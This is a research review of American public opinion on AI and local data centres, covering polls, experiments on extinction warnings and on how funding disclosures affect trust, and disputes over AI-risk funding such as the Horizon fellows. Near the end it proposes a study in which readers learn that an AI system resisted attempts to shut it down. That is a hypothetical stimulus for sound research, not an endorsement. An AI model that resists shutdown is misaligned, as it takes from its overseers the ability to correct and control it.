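The margin of error for the summer survey is 3.5 points. If the spring sample was about the same size, the margin for a change between the two surveys is about 5 points (3.5 times the square root of 2). A rise of 12 points is far too large to be chance. The 3-point fall in expected harm could easily be chance, and the true change was probably between a fall of 8 points and a rise of 2.

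A campaign that frightened people about AI in general should have raised both numbers, but only one rose. Annenberg's survey shows the same separation between views of AI and views of local data centres. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 per cent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 per cent of frequent users. Yet 64 per cent of the non-users and 60 per cent of the frequent users opposed a local data centre. Many people apparently like AI well enough but don't want to live near a data centre.

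This pattern doesn't rule out that campaigns influenced opinion. A campaign about water and electricity bills would produce the same result, whoever paid for it. Earlier warnings about AI could also have left many people with a lasting dislike of it, which turned into opposition once a developer proposed something they could vote against. And Annenberg asked about harm over ten years without mentioning extinction, so someone who feared for her job in March and for the human race in July would have given the same answer both times.

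To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know who saw which campaign. They could compare neighbouring counties in two television markets, only one of which carried a group's advertisements. If opposition rose equally in the counties with and without the advertisements, the advertisements probably had little effect.

### The reasons people give

In March 2026 Gallup asked about 1,000 adults whether they favoured or opposed an AI data centre in their area. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71 per cent were opposed, compared with 53 per cent for a nuclear power plant. A month later Gallup asked members of its online panel to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned data centres' use of resources, including 18 per cent who named water and 18 per cent who named energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality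 of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs.

AI itself came up less often. According to Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them*, 14 per cent of opponents expressed a negative view of AI in general, 13 per cent had a specific concern such as misuse, ethics or privacy, and 12 per cent worried about jobs. Gallup's report does not mention extinction. Some opponents in the first two groups may have had it in mind, but those groups together make up at most 27 per cent of opponents, and the share who meant extinction is probably a small fraction of that.

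The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a survey of more than 3,200 adults, found about 65 per cent against a local data centre. When the institute asked people to explain their views, "water" and "power" were the most common words among opponents in both parties. Democrats used "environment" more often than Republicans.

The institute also asked everyone who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22 per cent would accept only payments above $1 million. Someone who believed the data centre might help to destroy humanity would be unlikely to accept $10,000, though she might if she thought the developer would otherwise build it in the next county. The offer was also hypothetical, and people often name a different price when the offer is real.

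Objections to AI become more common when pollsters suggest them. Marquette Law School Poll (2026) gave Wisconsin voters a list of five costs in February and let them choose two. Water came first with 52 per cent, while 45 per cent chose the statement that AI is not something we should develop and only 35 per cent chose higher electricity costs. People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, so a list reminds them of objections they hold but might not have mentioned. The 45 per cent could include people who fear for their jobs or dislike chatbots, as well as people who fear extinction.

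The concerns people state also differ from those that best predict their opinion. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,000 people for researchers including Stephen Ansolabehere, who studies energy and public opinion. About two-thirds thought a data centre would raise local electricity prices, but worries about quality of life in the community were twice as important in explaining whether people supported data centres. Expecting higher bills can't explain why supporters and opponents disagree if both groups expect them.

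Two experiments suggest that dislike of AI accounts for part of the opposition. *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) presents a poll by the research company Public First, which is not the political network of the same name. The paper comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants America to build more data centres. Americans were 42 per cent in favour and 24 against when the data centres handled online banking, video and photographs, but 31 per cent in favour and 33 against when they trained AI models. The buildings would presumably use water and power in either case, so the difference must come from what people think of AI.

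The University of Virginia randomly assigned each person to judge a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), which draws on more than 7,300 responses collected since June, concludes that people judged the other facilities on their own merits but judged data centres according to their views of the AI industry.

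Complaints about water may therefore partly express a broader distrust of AI and the companies behind it, which makes the reasons people give weaker evidence of where their opposition began. Those reasons are still evidence against the idea that extinction warnings persuaded most opponents, since hardly anyone repeats those warnings when asked. They are weaker evidence against the idea that a campaign influenced opponents by adopting local complaints as its own message.

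### Who opposes data centres

In May 2026 the consulting firm Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters and found that only 8 per cent of those who opposed data centres knew of one near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. This seems at first to support the claim that the opposition is manufactured, because people with no experience of a data centre must have got their opinion from somewhere else.

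The figure means less than it seems to. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, reports that 8 per cent of all Americans are sure they have a data centre nearby, so opponents are no more likely than anyone else to know of one. The article's headline changes "know of" to "live near", a much stronger claim. Pew estimates that 38 per cent of Americans live within five miles of a data centre, so many people must have one nearby without knowing it. Some opponents may also be fighting a data centre that hasn't been built yet.

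Living near a data centre makes little difference to what people think of it. Pew found this, and Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026) reports Milltown's conclusion that attitudes to AI and big technology companies predict opposition better than distance does. The Spokesman-Review reports that support in Virginia collapsed even in regions far from the cluster of data centres outside Washington. Either national persuasion or ordinary news coverage would produce this result.

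If campaigns or the news turned people against data centres, those who had heard the most should be the most hostile, but the evidence is mixed. Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact* (2026) found in January that 67 per cent of people who had heard a lot about data centres called them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 per cent of those who had heard a little. In Wisconsin a month later, 74 per cent of voters who had heard a lot said the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits, but so did 73 per cent of those who had heard nothing.

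The difference may come from the questions. Marquette asked people to pick a side, while Pew allowed other answers, and people who know little about a subject are more likely to have no firm view. If so, hearing more makes people surer of their opinion without necessarily changing which side they take. Even Pew's result doesn't show that coverage changed anyone's mind, because people who already dislike data centres may follow the news about them more closely.

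Opponents don't much resemble the usual audience for effective altruism in universities and the technology industry. Jones found that total opposition did not differ meaningfully by education, income or race, or between cities and the countryside. Opposition was lowest in the West, at 63 per cent, and highest in the Midwest, at 76 per cent. Gallup also found no real difference by age in March, but by the summer Annenberg found 70 per cent opposed among people under 30 and 57 per cent among those 65 and older. This gap could fit a campaign that paid influencers, because young people watch a lot of online video, but it also fits the fear of starting a career just as AI takes over entry-level work.

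Comparing opinion across countries is another imperfect test of whether the opposition is manufactured. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. Public First's global survey likewise found much less support for data centres in the United States than elsewhere, according to ITIF. We would expect this pattern if AI-risk organisations had manufactured the opposition, since much of their money is American. But the United States also has the leading AI companies and is building data centres at enormous scale, which could also explain the pattern. Separating the two explanations would take a country with a lot of construction and few AI-risk organisations, or the reverse.

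### Where the parties differ

Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited in a June 2025 survey. Republicans had been more worried since 2021, so the gap closed while the subject became more political.

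The parties also largely agree about the speed of AI development. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2 per cent thought it was advancing too slowly. In a *Politico* poll that Alberto cites, 42 per cent of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and 49 per cent of those who voted for Kamala Harris said AI was developing too quickly.

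The gap between Republicans and Democrats on regulation depends on the question. In a University of Maryland survey, 84 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats agreed that AI programs should have to pass a government test before release. When Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, 80 per cent of Democrats said yes, but only 58 per cent of Republicans did. Annenberg's question was about the government's record, so answering it in 2026 meant judging the Trump administration.

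Trust in the government follows the same pattern. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In 2026 the figures were 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats. Republicans and Democrats distrusted AI companies equally in 2024, but in 2026, 65 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans lacked confidence in them to develop AI responsibly.

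The largest gap is over data centres. The table shows the share of Wisconsin voters who said in the Marquette poll that the costs of data centres outweigh the benefits.

| Wisconsin poll | All voters | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 55% | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| February 2026 | 70% | 55% | 76% | 85% |
| March 2026 | 69% | 62% | 69% | 77% |
| July 2026 | 76% | 67% | 71% | 88% |
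| August 2026 | 78% | 64% | 80% | 94% |

The parties were three points apart in October and 30 points apart by August. Some of the movement in between is noise, because each party makes up less than half of a sample of 800 to 900 people. Charles Franklin, who directs the poll, linked the lack of a gap in October to the issue being new, according to The Center Square's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025). Candidates had not yet campaigned on it.

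Political scientists use the term "elite cue" for a signal from a prominent figure that tells followers which position to take. Trump's enthusiasm for data centres may have been such a cue, pushing Democrats towards opposition and holding some Republicans back. But the candidates for governor of Wisconsin sent the opposite signals. The Daily Signal's *Data Center Backlash Upends Swing State Governor's Race* describes an advertisement in which the Republican, Tom Tiffany, attacked his Democratic opponent for supporting data centres. Opposition among Republicans also still rose by 11 points over the ten months, though more slowly than among Democrats.

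Opposition can be widespread even when few people consider the issue important. In August only 5 per cent of Wisconsin voters chose data centres as the issue that mattered most to them, while 43 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living. But a voter who is angry about her electricity bill and blames a data centre could have chosen either answer.

### Trust in AI scientists

Attacks on the funding of AI-risk research target the people who issue the warnings, so it matters how much the public already trusted AI researchers. An Annenberg study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.6 for scientists in general and 3.62 for climate scientists. AI scientists also scored lower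 for being unbiased, at 2.79 compared with about 3.3 for scientists in general.

AI scientists scored lowest on whether their work avoids unintended consequences, with 2.26 in 2024 and 2.33 in 2025. Climate scientists scored 2.99. Trust in AI scientists hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, even as more people used AI.

Most of these surveys came before David Sacks made his accusation of "propaganda money" in November 2025, so his accusation did not cause the low trust in AI scientists. The scores also don't measure trust in AI-risk researchers. Respondents may well take "AI scientist" to mean someone who builds AI, and people who distrust the builders might be more willing to listen to someone who warns against them.

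Political ideology explained only 2 to 7 per cent of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 31 per cent for climate scientists. Dror Walter, who led the study, said AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". The partisan gap that has since opened over data centres in Wisconsin suggests this could change quickly, though a dispute over data centres need not affect views of AI scientists.

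### How wording and sponsors change the results

Two polls taken in the same week of August 2026 found levels of opposition to data centres almost 30 points apart. Embold Research surveyed 2,045 registered voters for the research service Heatmap Pro between 8 and 13 August, and three-quarters said they would oppose a data centre near where they live, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Public First surveyed 2,007 adults for ITIF between 8 and 12 August, and 46 per cent were opposed.

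Much of the difference between polls comes from people who have no strong view. Gallup reported answers on a scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose" with no neutral option, and almost everyone took a side. Annenberg offered a neutral option, which 25 per cent chose in the summer. The last column of the table leaves out everyone who took neither side.

| Poll (2026) | Oppose | Support | Opponents among those who took a side |
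|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February and March | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup, March | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Milltown Partners, May | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| Annenberg, June and July | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| ITIF and Public First, August | 46% | 26% | 64% |
| Heatmap Pro, August | About 75% | 25% or less | 75% or more |

The 22-point gap between Gallup and Annenberg in the spring almost disappears on this measure, and the gap between the two August polls shrinks to about 11 points. The remaining difference could come from polling registered voters rather than all adults, or from question order. ITIF asked about data centres as one of ten kinds of development, and people who have just been thinking about power plants and motorways may judge a data centre differently.

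Milltown's result is harder to explain. Its poll had the largest sample in the table, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. Milltown recruited respondents from online panels, with extra people from five states with current data-centre projects, but other pollsters also recruit online and found far more opposition.

Details in a question can also change the answer. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a *Politico* poll in which 37 per cent supported a new data centre in their area and 28 per cent opposed it. Support fell to 23 per cent if it would add $5 a month to respondents' energy bills. Some people haven't thought the subject through. In a Caltech survey, some respondents gave inconsistent answers about local, state and national bans, apparently without realising that a national ban would also stop a data centre in their own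 county.

Comparing results from different pollsters as if they had asked the same question can produce a false trend. Tom's Hardware's *70% of Americans oppose data centers near their homes* described Gallup's 71 per cent as a massive jump from 47 per cent in late 2025, but Gallup had never asked the question before. Opposition did rise over those months, as the Marquette series shows, but it is impossible to say how much of the 24-point difference was real, since a change of wording alone can move the result by as much.

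Many of these polls have sponsors with something to gain. Milltown Partners advises AI companies, and its *Behind the backlash* offers readers "the messages most likely to move public opinion". Climate Power, which campaigns for renewable energy, found in *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* that support for data centres rises dramatically when they run on it. These results are not necessarily wrong, but sponsors choose which questions to ask and which answers to publish.

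Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy advocacy group, commissioned Morning Consult to poll 2,202 registered voters in July 2026. In ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), 80 per cent agreed that large technology companies have too much power over local communities when they negotiate over data centres. The figure would probably have been lower if ARI had also offered the opposite view, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them.

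ARI also found that 57 per cent preferred "clear rules", including community input and protection against higher bills, to a moratorium on all construction. But in August, 67 per cent of Wisconsin voters told Marquette that they favoured a ban of at least a year. Milltown found that 49 per cent of voters favoured a moratorium and 16 per cent opposed one. Many people would evidently accept either policy, so groups that want regulation and groups that want a halt can both cite polls in their favour.

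Poll results are more believable when they seem to hurt the sponsor's cause. ITIF reported that data centres were the least popular of the ten kinds of development in its poll, but that result was also useful to ITIF, which was trying to persuade policymakers that public opposition threatened America's lead in AI. In its press release, ITIF also claimed that a majority of Americans support data centres for online banking or video streaming, although the table below that claim shows 42 per cent support.

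## Experiments: how people respond to warnings and to news of who paid

Polls record what people think about AI but rarely show what changed their minds. Experiments can show this because researchers decide at random who reads what. With enough participants, the groups start out much the same in age, politics and earlier worries about AI, so if their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the reading caused the difference. Experiments are less realistic than actual campaigns, though. Participants usually read one short text and answer questions minutes later, whereas a campaign repeats its message for months and its opponents reply.

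Two kinds of experiment are relevant to the funding charge. Some test whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms, as the distraction claim predicts. In others, researchers tell participants who funded a study, or which party a source favours, and measure how much less participants believe the study or source.

### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

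*Big bang, low bar*, a philosopher's reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial, quotes the editors' advice to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The advice makes most sense if worrying about one danger makes people less concerned about others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that idea in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

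The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about the harms AI does now, and a third read five about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

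Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
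| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the warnings distracted people, the ratings of present harms should have fallen. Only one of the seven ratings fell, the impact rating in May. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of them would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After the correction for multiple tests, the fall in May had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

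The larger June experiment found a small rise instead. Judging by its p-value, the true change was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so any distraction among those participants was slight. But the May and June results differ by more than chance easily explains. This could be partly because half of the May participants were British, or because each of them rated only one statement about present harms, whereas the June participants rated all of them.

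Participants in June thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were picturing extinction. Many people may have imagined something milder, or given a high score to anything very bad.

Hoes announced the result on social media with a reference to "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, objects to the phrase but notes that any bias Hoes had would have worked against her finding, which makes the finding more believable. The post concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

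Her caution is sensible, because the experiment compared people who read extinction headlines with a control group that read nothing. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about a biased hiring program. Readers would then hear less about present harms, even if the extinction story itself did not reduce their concern about them.

Extinction warnings may also be too weak to distract many people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that talk of extinction has not mobilised the public. They say this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. Concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

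Trippenbach and his co-authors want the public to mobilise, so their paper is also advice to campaigners. An AI-risk organisation that followed that advice would talk about present harms even if it mainly feared extinction, and so would draw attention to those harms instead of distracting from them.

### Whether institutions get distracted

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept the Zurich result as evidence about individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. A person can take on a second worry without giving up the first, but a legislative committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget, so more for one subject can mean less for another. Experiments are of little help here because researchers can't randomly assign parliaments to hear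 warnings about extinction.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assessed the distraction claim one premise at a time. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a main target of the claim, so he has an interest in the answer, but readers can check each step themselves. In the paper's reconstruction, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

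For each effect, Swoboda and his co-authors asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone:

- Investment in generative AI (systems that produce text or images) did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply.
- Executives are prominent in the debate, but they are in most industries, and they usually play dangers down, as tobacco companies did.
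- Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which is strange behaviour for a company that wants people to talk about danger.
- California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks.

Swoboda and his co-authors judge the distraction claim "largely unsupported" but concede some trade-offs. For example, removing prejudice from a system's training data helps reduce discrimination but may do little to prevent loss of control. A company could also distract the public by speaking only of future systems and dismissing the harms of present ones.

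The paper's examples show that present harms still got attention, but not how much they would have got otherwise. Newsom's veto is evidence that he was not distracted, but by then legislators and campaigners had already spent time on the bill. The paper also cites evidence that Google searches about AI ethics grew or held steady. Interest in AI as a whole soared after ChatGPT, so searches that only held steady would have become a smaller share of all searches about AI.

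A better test of the distraction claim would count newspaper stories about AI's present harms each week before and after events such as the pause letter of March 2023. The claim would have the evidence it now lacks if those stories became less common when coverage of extinction surged, then recovered when that coverage declined.

### How much trust a conflict of interest costs

The best measurements of how people respond to learning about a conflict of interest come from economics. In the working paper *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2024), Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 Americans and more than 1,000 economists. Participants read short descriptions of imaginary findings, seven in economics and two in science, and said how much they believed each one. They then learned something about the author, the sponsor or the data and said how it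 changed their trust.

On average, a conflict of interest cut trust in the economics findings by 30 per cent, with a fall of 34 per cent among the public and 25 per cent among leading economists. The table shows averages across both groups for particular disclosures.

| What participants learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The company that supplied the data could review the results before publication | −52% |
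| The author was seeking a seat on a company board | −42% |
| An interested company had paid the author a consulting fee | −40% |
| A private company had paid the author $400,000 as an expert witness | −36% |
| An interested company had given the author a research grant | −34% |
| The author was a Republican donor and the finding suited Republicans | −32% |
| The government had paid the author $400,000 as an expert witness | −21% |
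| The author was a Democratic donor and the finding suited Democrats | −19% |
| The data were public | +4% |
| The company that supplied the data had given up its right to review the paper | +12% |

The ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. Participants chose phrases, and Barrios and his co-authors counted "somewhat" less trust as a fall of 20 per cent and "seriously" less trust as a fall of 50 per cent. Participants also knew the survey was about conflicts of interest, so some may have given the answer they thought a careful reader should give.

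Trust depended more on whether a payment had been made than on its size. A consulting fee of $10,000 cut trust by 37 per cent, and a fee of $1 million cut it by 44 per cent. If people react to AI-risk research in the same way, most of the damage would come from the news that an interested party had paid at all, and it may make little difference whether a critic puts the funding at half a billion dollars or three times as much.

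The public also gave authors no credit for changing their minds. Ordinary Americans trusted an imaginary economist's new study 19 per cent less when they learned she had written a book in favour of higher taxes, even when the study contradicted the book. Economists trusted her slightly more if the study contradicted the book and slightly less if it didn't. An AI-risk researcher who reports that a system is safe may likewise gain the trust of other experts but not of the public.

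Experts were more forgiving of conflicts in their own speciality. When the author of a study on a trading strategy had taken $1 million from a company that used the strategy, financial economists lowered their trust by 15 per cent and economists who study competition between firms lowered theirs by 36 per cent. When the author was a paid witness in a merger case, financial economists lowered their trust by 39 per cent and competition economists by 23 per cent. AI-risk researchers and their critics in AI ethics may likewise each be too relaxed about their own funders.

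What people already expect affects the result too. Barrios and his co-authors call the full loss of value from a conflict the discount, D. They calculate it from the fall in trust after a disclosure, r, and the share of papers that readers expected to have a conflict anyway, λ:

D = r / (1 − λ(1 − r))

With r at 30 per cent and λ at 59 per cent, their estimate for a leading economics journal, D is about 51 per cent, so a paper with a conflict is worth about half as much to a reader as one without. The discount is bigger than the fall in trust because suspicious readers had marked the paper down before they learned of the conflict.

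For the same reason, people may react little to a disclosure because they already distrust the research. Suppose readers trust a paper with a conflict of interest half as much as one without. Learning that a paper has a conflict would cut their trust in it by 44 per cent if they had expected a fifth of papers to have one, but by only 9 per cent if they had expected nine in ten to. Americans already rate AI scientists as less trustworthy than scientists in general, so news of a sponsor might barely affect them in an experiment because they had already assumed a conflict.

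### Company partners in health research

Company involvement also lowers trust in health research. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments. In the first, 526 Americans judged a planned study of the dangers of trans fats. Each was shown one of 15 combinations of partners, chosen at random and drawn from the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning nonprofit. Participants said, for example, whether they expected the partners to hide unwelcome findings.

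Across the experiments, people considered a research partnership less fair when it included a company, and so were less willing to accept its research as legitimate. Besley and his co-authors chose Kellogg's because students in an earlier test liked it better than similar firms, so a less popular company might have lowered perceived fairness more. A US study by Kimin Eom of the Australian National University found that information about scientists' financial motives lowers trust in science, according to ANU Reporter (2024).

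Lower trust does not always change what people do. Besley and his co-authors cite research finding that patients were not much less willing to join a medical trial when the researchers had a financial interest. But Barrios and his co-authors cite a survey in which 500 doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after a government-funded one. People who hear that rich donors paid for a warning about AI might trust it less and still want AI regulated, particularly if they have other reasons to.

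### Disclosures that raise trust

Two disclosures in the economics experiment raised participants' trust, apparently because the news was better than they had feared. Trust rose by 12 per cent when participants learned that a credit card company had supplied the data but given up its right to review the paper, and by 4 per cent when they learned that the data were public.

Nearly all of this gain came from economists. Giving up the right of review raised trust by 23 per cent among ordinary economists and 19 per cent among leading ones, but by only 3 per cent among the public, an increase that could be due to chance. Rules that keep donors away from results, like those the Tarbell Center says it has for journalism, may therefore reassure editors and academics but do little to reassure voters. AI-risk organisations would still gain something by publishing such rules, because officials and journalists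 often decide which warnings reach the public.

### What happens when a source looks partisan

Attacks on AI-risk organisations often concern their politics as well as their money. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) tested how looking partisan affects the way people see a scientist. They showed 1,704 Americans five invented scientists, each with a short biography and a real Twitter post that signalled strong, moderate or no support for a party. A repeat of the experiment with 2,000 other people gave the same main results.

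On average, participants found the neutral scientist most credible. They rated strongly Republican scientists 39 per cent less credible, strongly Democratic ones 11 per cent less, and moderates of either party 7 to 9 per cent less. Ratings differed greatly between Democratic and Republican participants. Democrats found a strongly Republican scientist 60 per cent less credible than a neutral one but rated neutral and Democratic scientists about the same. Republicans found a strongly Democratic scientist 26 per cent less credible than a neutral one, a moderate Democrat 16 per cent less, and a moderate Republican slightly more.

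These results suggest that if AI-risk researchers came to look like Democrats, they would lose credibility with Republicans but keep most of it with Democrats. The accusation would then divide their audience by party rather than lower everyone's trust. Researchers might also lose credibility without joining a side. In a further test, Alabrese and her co-authors found that an economist who only posted about politically charged research became less credible to people whose views the research contradicted.

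A partisan label also makes a source less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found this with ChatGPT in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. In December 2025 and January 2026, they asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT had three turns to talk each person out of the belief and was told to stay truthful.

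Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message, and a quarter read a general statement that AI systems can be biased. Another quarter read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The last quarter read the same message and facts about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed.

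Without a warning, ChatGPT reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The strongest warning cut that effect by 28 per cent, to 0.86 points, and the share of people who completely reversed their opinion fell from 34 to 22 per cent. A general warning about bias made no measurable difference, because participants had to be told that the bias was against their own side.

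The facts about Altman were all true, and they could make him look like a supporter of either party. Republicans read that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. A critic of AI-risk donors can select from real payments in the same way. But the claim about ChatGPT's training data alone cut the chatbot's influence by 23 per cent, and adding Altman's donations, statements and photograph cut it only a little more. The extra loss could be due to chance.

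Participants who saw the strongest warning still listened, and they wrote and argued more. ChatGPT kept over 70 per cent of its influence, so an attack on a source need not destroy the effect of a good argument. But each participant had only one conversation, minutes after the warning, so the experiment can't show what months of repeated attacks would do.

### How well these results apply to AI-risk organisations

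None of these experiments tested the accusation itself. No participant read that effective altruists or an AI company had paid for a warning about AI, or saw a party leader attack such a warning. The finding that trust falls when a source seems to have something to gain probably applies here, since it appears in economics, health and conversations with a chatbot, but the percentages are much less likely to apply.

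One reason is that the sponsor's interest is less obvious in AI-risk research than in food research. A food company clearly benefits if trans fats look safe. If Anthropic pays for research that makes AI look dangerous, some people will take it as an admission against the company's own interest and believe it more. Others, who accept the capture claim, will see a company lobbying for rules that hurt its rivals, and may trust the research less.

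Philanthropic funding is an even harder case. Barrios and his co-authors consider grants from private foundations less troubling than company money, because foundations typically pay regardless of the results. Critics of Coefficient dispute this. Many people have never heard of effective altruism, so "funded by effective altruists" might mean nothing to them. An experimenter would have to explain the phrase, and people would probably react differently to an explanation that mentions malaria nets than to one that mentions Sam Bankman-Fried.

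A direct test would give people a short report from a research institute about a new AI system. Half would read that the system resisted attempts to shut it down, and half that it shut down normally. Within each half, one group would learn nothing about the institute's funding, while others would read that the money came from the government, from a foundation linked to effective altruism, or from an AI company. If the news about funding lowered belief in both versions equally, people would be reacting to the sponsor in general. If it lowered belief only in the alarming version, they would be treating the sponsor as biased towards alarm, as critics do when they call the research paid advocacy.

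The researchers would test for an elite cue by adding an attack on the institute's donors and randomly attributing it to a Trump official, a Democratic senator or no one in particular. Each version would need about 700 readers to detect an effect about two-thirds as large as the one DiGiuseppe and Robison found, and about four times as many to detect a difference of that size between Republicans and Democrats.

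Besides trust in the institute, the researchers should measure belief in the danger, support for safety tests and willingness to accept a local data centre, and ask again a month later. If the accusation made people doubt the institute but didn't change their view of the data centre, attacks on AI-risk donors would be a poor way to reduce the backlash. If opposition to the data centre fell as well, people would be treating AI-risk research and local protest as one cause, as Trump does.

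## Disputes over laws and critics, 2023 to 2025

Politicians, investors and companies have used the funding charge in real disputes. A history of a dispute can establish the order of events, who used which argument and what followed, but not what would have happened without the accusation. The four disputes below are also not typical, since people remember them for their bitterness. They still help test the capture claim, because a specific bill gives a company a reason to reveal which rules it wants.

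### The Horizon fellows, 2023

Bordelon (2023) reported in the October *Politico* article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped to start in 2022 with nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Three senators who led the Senate's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to need a government licence to work on advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

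Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would promote licensing. She said only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench them. OpenAI and Anthropic would be among those to benefit, and both had ties to Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Bordelon found that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board and that Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Daniela Amodei.

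The best evidence that someone in this network was promoting licences concerns the RAND Corporation, a think tank, rather than the fellows. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people outside RAND. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. That month Open Philanthropy granted RAND $5.5 million to study the risks of advanced AI. A RAND spokesman said the document was not final and that no funder may influence RAND's analysis. Alstott was a well-known effective altruist, so he may have favoured licences long before the grant, and that would explain the timing as well as bias would.

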